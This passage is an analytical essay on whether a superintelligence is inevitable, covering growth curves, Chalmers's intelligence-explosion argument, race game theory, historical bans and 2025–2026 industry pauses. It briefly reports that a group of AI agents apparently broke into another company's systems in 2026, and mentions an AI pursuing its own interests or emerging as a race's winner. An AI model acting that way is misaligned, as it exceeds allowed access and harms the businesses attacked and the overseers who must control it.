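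American use went well past the ceiling. The survey series in Pew Research Center's *Internet use* starts at 52% of adults in 2000. By 2025, according to Pew's *Daily internet use is the norm for U.S. adults*, 90% of adults went online every day and only 4% did not use the internet. Modis was counting the whole population and Pew counts only adults, but his forecast was still too low. Adults make up nearly four fifths of Americans, so if 95% of them are online, the total is above 72% even if no children are. Use outside the United States and the European Union also passed its forecast ceiling of a third. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about two thirds of the world's population was online in 2022, which would have been impossible under that ceiling because about nine tenths of people live outside those two regions.

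Modis expected a new S-curve to begin after a decade or so of slow growth. But if a new curve can begin whenever the old one levels off, the old curve's ceiling does not prevent a singularity, which was Kurzweil's original point.

New methods similarly upset two of his other curves. He showed American oil production tapering off, but drillers learnt to extract oil from shale, and output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. For computer chips, he allowed at most an eightfold increase in the number of transistors. The Intel processor he expected in 2012 has about three billion, so his ceiling was roughly 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion, although it is a graphics processor and Modis was plotting Intel's microprocessors.

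The exponential has also failed a test. Kurzweil's book used a set of historical turning points that Modis had collected, running from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis fitted both an S-curve and an exponential to them. The S-curve put the next turning point in 2033. The exponential put it in 2009, followed by others in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. Even if modern AI counts as one or two of these turning points, there have been far fewer than the exponential predicted. Modis warned that the dates could be out by more than 20 years, and the data were poor, since one of the timelines behind them consisted of his own guesses. He also wondered whether there had been any acceleration at all. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so a list of turning points compiled at any date will seem to cluster near the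 present.

Neither record supports a general law about the shape of growth. Modis was right that each curve bends, but he couldn't say where. New methods often arrive, as Kurzweil said, but he had no proof that they always do.

### The effort behind a steady trend

Kurzweil's law depends on people putting ever greater resources into a technology as it improves. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much greater the resources have to be. They split growth into two factors:

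$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years, so keeping growth constant requires doubling the number of researchers over the same period. It found the same pattern in Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

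These figures are strong evidence against the idea that technology advances by itself. Moore's law looked like a smooth curve because companies kept hiring to sustain it. Kurzweil himself quotes an IBM researcher, Randy Isaac, who thought the law was just a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil rejects this as too shallow, but both could be right, since an industry may aim at a rate of improvement that physics allows.

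Chips improved throughout the period the study covers, so it does not show that progress is about to stop. It measures productivity as percentage growth per researcher, which can fall even while each researcher adds far more in absolute terms. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions in the 2010s. The researchers it counts are also human, and their number cannot double forever. If machines could do the research, the supply of researchers might grow much faster. Whether that would outpace the fall in productivity depends on the returns to research, which the study's 13-year figure alone doesn't determine.

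### From AI to AI++

Chalmers reaches his conclusion without extending a trend. He thinks improvements in hardware are a poor guide because the bottleneck is software, and nobody had found the right algorithms when he wrote. His argument has three premises, each qualified by "absent defeaters": (1) there will be AI, as intelligent as an average human, within centuries; (2) if there is AI, there will be AI+, more intelligent than any human, within decades; and (3) if there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, within decades.

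Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed a history too long and complicated to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers thought the evidence favoured his premise on balance, but he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half.

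The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, and Chalmers thought people would probably improve the learning algorithm soon after it produced a human-level system.

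The computer scientist Toby Walsh singled out this step in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he accused singularity theorists of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. A program that learns to recognise speech has not learnt how to improve learning algorithms. People, too, can learn a new skill far more easily than they can learn to learn better in general. Walsh pointed out that deep learning, the method behind the advances of his time, had not improved itself, and that its human designers had worked hard for every improvement. This is less true now, because AI systems do part of the engineering that goes into their successors. His distinction still matters, but it weakens the second premise only if human engineers can't do the extending themselves. Walsh thought they could, since he expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and denied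 only that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow.

The real disagreement is therefore over the third premise. Chalmers assumes that if the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer, it will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He calls this a proportionality thesis. The AI+ could then design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, and so on. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

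Walsh's main reply is that returns may diminish, as they have in most AI research once the easy gains are gone. Intelligence could then keep improving forever and still level off. Chalmers considers this the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that small differences in ability sometimes lead to large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average human, who designs nothing of the kind. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Turing drew on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, so not all of the difference came from his own mind.

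Chalmers adds that even a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that speed alone is not enough, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But a machine at Turing's level running a thousand times faster differs from the dog because it can already do the relevant work.

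Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold. Supporters of a singularity say that we are the only animals able to design new minds, but they still have to prove that we can design one good enough to start an intelligence explosion. Walsh suspects that intelligence has limits, and sees no reason to assume that those limits are far above human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum, though neither of them can measure where the maximum is.

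Exponential growth in computing power can produce only linear growth in results. If solving a puzzle with *n* pieces takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more piece in the same time, so doubling its speed every year adds one piece a year. Walsh concedes that such calculations mostly concern the hardest cases and that AI programs often find shortcuts. Still, he expects that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to solve some problems.

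The argument also depends on a link between the ability that improves itself and the abilities people care about. A machine might become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at medicine or at preventing wars. Chalmers suggests that a superb designer could at least design other systems with those skills, but he leaves open how closely the skills are correlated. If the correlation is weak, programming ability could explode while human affairs stayed much the same.

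### Defeaters and probabilities

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or machines could take the next step but don't want to, or in which someone stops them. An AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers made it that way or because it saw that a successor was not in its interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacles.

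Chalmers defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems from using an ability that they have, so the term does not cover every reason why a singularity might not happen. If human intelligence turned out to be the highest possible, for example, the argument's second premise would be false, but no defeater would be involved. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, read the term more broadly. He complained that "absent defeaters" means absent anything that may get in the way, which would make the argument trivial. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry in places, since a lack of resources can look like either bad circumstances or a lack of ability. Under his definition, the conclusion is not trivial, but it is conditional, and the condition sets aside the obstacle that he considers most likely.

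Putting the defeaters back makes the chain longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five claims has a probability of 0.9: AI will arrive, someone will extend it to AI+, AI+ will lead to AI++, no disaster will intervene, and nobody will choose to stop. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Someone who finds every step very likely should then give the conclusion odds only a little better than even.

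But the claims probably aren't independent. A world war, for example, could both destroy laboratories and persuade governments to ban the research. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a single obstacle that would make all five claims false, and that they are otherwise independent. Each claim can still have an overall probability of 0.9, but the probability that all five are true rises to about 0.82. Depending on how the claims are related, that probability could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two ever fail together, to 0.9, if they are always all true or all false. One solution is to estimate the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the estimates is then correct, whatever the correlations.

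A chain like this also describes only one route to a singularity. Chalmers mentions others, such as enhancing human brains, and each additional route raises the overall probability. But a singularity is strictly inevitable only if its probability is 1 whatever people do, and a list of merely likely steps can't establish that.

### The trend in 2026

Recent AI progress has been fast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's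 GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, lists a score of 167.

This is good evidence against the view that AI progress had already levelled off, but much weaker evidence about where progress will end. The best score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, but whether that amounts to exponential growth depends on the scale. As Walsh pointed out about intelligence in general, growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. The scores also summarise test results, and a model can improve on the tests without improving equally at designing its successors. Modis's difficulty also applies, since two years of steady gains fit the lower part of a very tall S-curve as well as they fit unlimited growth.

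Even if the trend fit the data perfectly, its continuation would depend on people's choices. Astronomers can predict the eclipse of 2027 from the Moon's past motion because that motion doesn't depend on what people do. The index, however, has risen while companies spent rapidly growing sums on chips, electricity and researchers. If they stopped training new models, the best score would soon stop rising. Ruling that out requires an argument about what companies and governments will choose to do.

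## Does competition make it inevitable, or can people decline to build it?

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation gives its owners an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that any safety rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous version.

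In Vinge's argument, every government is free to stop building the machine, but each has the same overriding reason to continue. The argument does not depend on a smooth trend, but it fails if building the machine gives no real advantage or if the rivals find a way to stop together.

### Competition as selection

Allan Dafoe has turned this reasoning into a general theory of history, which he explained to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argues that a community can adopt or ignore a new technology for its own reasons, but every community needs resources and must eventually compete with its neighbours for them, through trade or war. If one group gains an edge from the technology, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Opponents of technological determinism used to say that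 technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, a policy that lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade. Over the next fifteen years the Japanese overthrew the old order and set out to learn everything they could from the West. Dafoe says Japan lost firearms technology altogether. This is an overstatement, because lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns against wild boar, but Japan did fall far behind and could not keep Perry out.

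The policy lasted so long partly because Japan is an island, as Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out. This kind of selection also starts only after someone has the technology and has benefited from it. Perry already had steamships, but nobody has a superintelligence, so a government that declines to build one is worrying about a power its rivals may never have. And if a superintelligence destroyed the country that built it, selection would favour the countries that had refused, provided the disaster didn't spread to them.

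Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*, that AI will inevitably replace human labour entirely. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can delay its arrival at the valley floor by banning some technologies and pursuing others, but they can't prevent it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Fully replacing human labour would transform human affairs, but it is not the same as an intelligence explosion.

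Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that inventors often discover the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of the other's work. They conclude from such cases that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

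This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, but much weaker evidence about what happens when many people refuse together, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Invention also doesn't always follow discovery quickly. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

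Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids. The comparison leaves out iron tools, guns, wheeled carts and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked and which helped a small Spanish force conquer them. The conquest supports Dafoe's theory but counts against the idea that every society develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.

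Their examples of failed bans are more relevant. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. But in all three cases, governments were trying to contain something that people had already built. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. An innovator needs capital, educated colleagues and the prospect of profit, while an imitator has a working design to copy. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a ban would have to prevent innovation, although the chips and many of the methods that might lead to it have already spread.

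Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can at least speed up some technologies relative to others. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could have developed before cars became common. But Dafoe doubts that such chances come up often. A planner has to find two workable paths at a point where extra effort would make a difference, then predict where each leads.

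### When is racing the best choice?

Game theory can show exactly when Vinge's argument works. Grace describes an arms race between two sides that each have ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other has. The table shows what each side gains or loses, with A's result first.

| | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1, −1 | +9, −10 |
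| **A refrains** | −10, +9 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by refraining. If B refrains, A gains 9 by building and nothing by refraining. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both build and each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge's argument assumes.

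Now suppose that if one or both sides build the machine, there is a 50% chance that everyone is destroyed and each side loses its ten units. If they survive, the old rules apply. A side that builds alone uses one unit to build and then has equal chances of losing ten and gaining ten, so its average result is −1.

| | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A refrains** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

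A should still build if B builds, because losing 6 is better than losing 10. But if B refrains, A should refrain as well, because breaking even is better than losing 1, so neither choice is dominant any more. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them may run off after a hare. If both sides refrain, neither has a reason to start building.

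Only the estimate of the danger differs between the two tables. If *p* is the probability that building destroys everyone, a side that builds alone can expect

$$-1 - 10p + 10(1-p) = 9 - 20p$$

If the rival refrains, building is better than refraining only if *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, the loss is 1 + 10*p* from building and 10 from refraining, so building is better if *p* is below 0.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 0.45 and a stag hunt when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9. Above 0.9, refraining is better whatever the rival does.

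Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. In particular, the tables treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is more than eight times as bad, even a 10% chance of it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Vinge's example is a world where all governments are in deadly fear. If they fear that the machine would kill them, his argument is weakest there, because the first table would no longer describe their situation.

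But a stag hunt can easily end with both sides building. If A thinks B will build with probability *x*, then in the second table building gives A an average of −1 − 5*x* and refraining gives −10*x*. A should therefore build whenever *x* is above 20%, which means whenever it is less than 80% sure that B will refrain. The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If A thinks the result has a 5% chance of killing everyone and B thinks the chance is 50%, A will build whatever B does, and B will then build too, despite the risk it sees. One competitor who thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race, and this is a better defence of Vinge's conclusion than the one he gave.

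Racing may not be the best response even to a rival who is certain to race. Grace tried a model in which each side divides its effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. She set the chance that unsafe AI causes doom at only 7%, and assumed that a side working only on safety had no chance of winning but that half of the benefit of its safety work went to its rival. The side facing a determined racer still did best by working only on safety, because losing to a fairly safe winner was better than winning without safety. Grace calls such models flawed, and says that plausible changes to the numbers can reverse the result.

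AI companies are plainly in a hurry, but this does not show what incentives they face. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. It looks like a chess tournament, even though the organisers don't reward chess. She wrote in *Time* in 2023 that one side can at least win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of a race to build advanced AI might be the AI itself.

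### Technologies that people held back

People have declined to build quite a few valuable technologies that they could have built, so competition does not always defeat restraint. Their restraint has taken different forms. A *delay* postpones the work for a time. A *conditional pause* lasts until something specific happens, such as a successful safety test. A *permanent refusal* has no end. Chalmers's motivational defeaters cover all three, but only a permanent refusal would prevent a singularity for good.

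Nuclear power is a well-documented case of delay. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three turning points: the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to shut down its reactors. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies built fewer plants and so learnt less about building them cheaply, which discouraged building further. But France, which borders both Italy and Germany, went on generating most of its electricity from nuclear power.

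If advanced AI needs large facilities full of specialised chips, inspectors can find them as they can find nuclear reactors. But they would then have to work out what the chips were doing, and a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Barnett and colleagues object that giving up nuclear power is easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no such substitute.

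Geoengineering comes closer to AI in how tempting it is. AI Impacts estimates that deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits for a cost of $1–10 billion. Yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments, so nobody can show that the method is safe. The restraint began early, in a small research community where a few prestigious people could set the norms. It was also fragile, as the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in the two years after one journal editor broke the taboo. AI research is far past that early stage, and many thousands of people have built careers on it.

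Human cloning is harder to reconcile with the competition argument. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, although doing so might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who used gene editing to create babies. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or even centuries to give a country any advantage. The reply is reasonable, but it limits their claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. They also give no deadline for bans to fail, so they can count any ban that still holds as a delay that hasn't ended yet.

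They consider nuclear weapons the proper test, since no other weapon can replace them. The record is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and there are still only nine. Treaties, alliances and threats persuaded many capable countries not to build the bomb. But no treaty stopped the first countries from building it, and limiting the number of owners may not help with superintelligence, since a single AI system might endanger the whole world. By contrast, AI Impacts observes of nuclear waste that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

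Biological weapons show what can go wrong when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then ran an enormous secret programme. The treaty had no inspections, so the other members relied on trust. In the terms of the second table, they assumed that *x* was low when it was close to 1.

AI Impacts itself doubts how much these cases prove. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no single company or country would receive most of that money, so perhaps nobody was tempted on that scale. The profits from AI are easier to keep. But AI Impacts also describes a mechanism that could carry over to AI. An ethics board has to approve any vaccine trial that deliberately infects volunteers. The board gets the blame if a volunteer dies and little credit if the vaccine arrives sooner, so it tends to refuse. A similar board for AI could be just as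 cautious if a government gave it the power to refuse approval.

The cases also come from people who were looking for restraint. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidates, and says many need much more analysis. Such a list can refute the claim that restraint never works, but not show how often it works, because nobody has made a matching list of failed attempts.

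### What a ban would have to cover

Governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy when the technology was new. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international authority in charge. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson researchers have drawn is that rivals are unlikely to see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Another is that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even though most of them fail.

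*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for the kind of halt MIRI now campaigns for. It would restrict the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. Inspectors would often find it hard to tell which research qualifies, since a better method for training a medical system may work just as well on a general one.

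*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could enforce such a ban. They would forbid training runs that used more than a set amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and install hardware that detects forbidden training. Other countries would verify all of this. The ban would apply only to training new AI systems, so people could keep using existing ones.

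Research restrictions are necessary because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If someone finds a way to train the same system with a tenth of the computing power, the limit has to fall to a tenth as well. After enough such discoveries, it would have to cover ordinary businesses and universities. The monitoring gives each government evidence about whether its rivals are building, and in a stag hunt that evidence can be enough to make refraining the sensible choice.

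### Pledges and pauses in 2025 and 2026

No government has banned the development of superintelligence, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Some 68,000 people signed it in late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). The prohibition would be conditional rather than permanent, though the statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus. *From Slaves to Synths?* expresses doubt that prohibition is enough, because it may drive development underground or offshore.

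A few months later, one of the leading AI companies acted much as Vinge would have predicted. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause only with such a lead gives competitors little reason to pause as well.

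Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that this time OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

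These pauses are evidence against the crude version of the competition argument, in which no leading company can stop at all. They are weaker evidence about longer pauses, because a company loses little ground in two weeks, and one whose agents are attacking other businesses has good reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI's second pause had a condition, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

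Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Coordinating the pace would change the competitive incentives, but it requires competitors to agree about the danger. Days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

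The American government has refused to impose a slowdown. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors might make later promises easier to believe, but a company can leave whenever the promises become burdensome.

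Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that four days before the accord, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments. The channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it does not give either side the information a stag hunt requires, which is what the other is training. So far, AI companies have shown that they can delay their own work and set conditions for a pause, though they judge for themselves whether those conditions are met. Competing countries have not yet agreed on a pause with conditions that each could check.

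No one could point to a permanent refusal in the historical record, because a ban that has lasted fifty years may still fail in the fifty-first. Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a 90% chance of surviving each decade. Its chance of surviving a century is then

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The ban would have to become more secure over time to last much longer, and cheaper training would make that difficult. This is the best reason to agree with Barnett and colleagues that bans cause delay. But it does not support their claim that the outcome is fixed, because even on these pessimistic figures the ban has about a one-in-three chance of outlasting everyone who signed it.

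## If it is coming anyway, why work for it?

Someone who believes a singularity is bound to come still needs a reason to work for it, because certainty that something will happen is not generally a reason to bring it about. Everyone knows they will die, for example, but almost no one treats that as a reason to die sooner. Certainty seems more like an excuse for doing nothing, which philosophers were already debating more than two thousand years ago.

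### The patient and the doctor

Cicero's *De Fato* ("On Fate"), written in 44 BC, retells a puzzle from Greek philosophy known as the lazy argument. A sick man wonders whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one. If he is fated not to recover, no doctor can save him. Either way, calling is pointless. Cicero remarked that anyone who accepted this reasoning would spend a whole life doing nothing.

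The same reasoning would imply that AI researchers should stop working, since the singularity will either come or not, and that their opponents should stop campaigning.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the lazy argument that effort is pointless if the outcome is fated. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, that is a simple fact and holds whatever he does. But Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo the wrestler cannot be fated to compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning that the result and the act are fated together. A patient may be fated to recover because he is fated to call the doctor.

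The lazy argument therefore wrongly infers "he will recover whatever he does" from "he will recover". A singularity is clearly a compound event, because nobody expects a superintelligence to come about without people working to build it.

Carneades, who led the rival Academy in the following century, objected to Chrysippus's argument. If earlier causes settle the patient's call as firmly as his recovery, nothing is in his power and he isn't really choosing. Carneades was sure that some things are in our power, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate. His objection is a problem for anyone who tells researchers that their decisions are already settled and then asks them to decide to build a superintelligence. A follower of Chrysippus could reply that the request is one of the causes that settle the decision.

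Chrysippus's reply removes a reason for doing nothing without giving a reason to act. The patient calls the doctor because he wants to get well and expects the doctor to help, and he would have the same reason if his recovery were uncertain. Likewise, inevitability alone can't justify the second premise of the case for a singularity as a goal, that whoever sees it is inevitable has reason to work on it. That reason has to come from how good the result would be and how much difference the work would make.

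### Leaving it to other people

Many Marxists believed that socialism was inevitable and also asked people to risk prison for it. The socialist writer Molyneux asks why anyone needs to fight for socialism if Marx proved that it was inevitable. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler had mocked the Marxists of his time by comparing them to a party for promoting an eclipse of the moon. In an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history, the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered that the comparison was absurd, because human action is among the conditions for a revolution but not for an eclipse. He added that a belief in inevitability need not make people passive, and gave the English Puritans and the early Muslims as examples of believers with exceptional energy. For him, the deciding question was whether a person's own activity was a link in the chain of events.

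The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why anyone should struggle for a revolution that is bound to happen in "Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency", an essay in *History, Labour and Freedom* (1988). He had already given part of an answer in a footnote to an earlier book, *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, which Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes. He wrote that if the revolution is inevitable, it is so because of what people, "being rational, are bound to do", and not in spite of what they do. Left Voice, a socialist website, wrongly calls this view fatalism. A fatalist in Cicero's sense thinks that the result will come whatever people do, whereas Cohen thought that it would come through their actions. Vinge's argument from competition has the same form as Cohen's, with governments in place of workers.

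Cohen's version avoids the lazy argument but faces what economists call the free-rider problem. If enough other workers are bound to revolt, any one worker can stay at home and still enjoy socialism afterwards. Bertram and Carling (2016) explain in *Zabrnięcie w rewolucję* ("Stumbling into Revolution") that right-wing critics have long used this problem to argue that no rational, self-interested worker would join a revolution. Suppose that success would be worth £10,000 to a worker, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that her taking part decides the outcome. Her expected gain from going is then a penny, which is less than the cost of travelling there.

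Anyone who works for a singularity because it is inevitable faces a dilemma. If it will come whatever anyone does, their effort makes no difference to whether it comes. If it will come because people will work for it, they can leave the work to those people and still benefit, since a machine that cured ageing would presumably cure it even for people who hadn't helped build the machine.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that Singularitarians were united because each of them counted the others' success as their own. That makes it more tempting to leave the work to others, since a person who feels that way loses nothing by doing so. He also wanted each of them to treat the singularity as a personal goal, and wrote that if every other Singularitarian died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on. But the last survivor has no free-rider problem, because she has nobody to leave the work to. It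 is harder to explain why the thousandth recruit should work when 999 others already are.

One reason is private reward. An engineer may build AI for a salary, shares or fame, but these would be equally good reasons to build an accounting program. Another reason is concern for other people. If the worker counts the benefit to a million people like herself, her penny becomes £10,000, which is many times the fare. Cohen thought that moral conviction explained why Marxists joined struggles when any one of them could have stayed at home without doing harm.

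An altruist still has to make some difference. Plekhanov imagined a supporter who hears that the great event is certain and goes to sleep until it happens. The forecaster had counted the supporter's efforts among the causes, so unless somebody else makes up for them, the event may come later than forecast, less completely, or not at all. Many capable people compete for research jobs at the leading AI companies, so someone who turns one down is usually replaced. She would have contributed only the difference between her work and her replacement's.

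### Who controls it, and what kind it is

Even if a singularity is certain, effort might change when it comes, what kind it is and who controls it. According to Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the first company with AGI would become perhaps the wealthiest and most powerful in the world, and the first military power with it could make the others surrender. The essay also expects some possible outcomes to be deeply harmful and others profoundly good. It lists six views that make someone a singularitarian. None of them is that people should try to bring a singularity about, so the word had lost the meaning Yudkowsky wanted for it.

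Control is a reason for a group to build the machine if it trusts itself more than its rivals. But the rivals can reason the same way, and only one group can be first. If ten groups join the race to keep the machine out of the wrong hands, at least nine will fail, and all ten will have hurried its arrival. In 2000 Yudkowsky did not think control was at stake. He compared the forces involved to a tidal wave crossing a pond, which would affect everyone alike whatever their ideology. If so, nobody needed to hurry to win control. Even if control was at stake, his own rule was that a Singularitarian had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian win.

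The hope of changing what kind of singularity comes is a better reason to act. Believing that a singularity is inevitable strengthens this reason, just as knowing that a flood is coming strengthens the case for building barriers. But this reason mostly supports safety research, which someone could fund while hoping that nobody ever builds the machine. Whether it also supports building the machine sooner depends on timing.

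### Would an early singularity save humanity?

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he gave little argument for it. Yudkowsky's *Principles* argues for it on the grounds that somebody will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people can choose only which comes first. It favors superintelligence because an intelligence can at least have a conscience. The same argument lay behind Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology.

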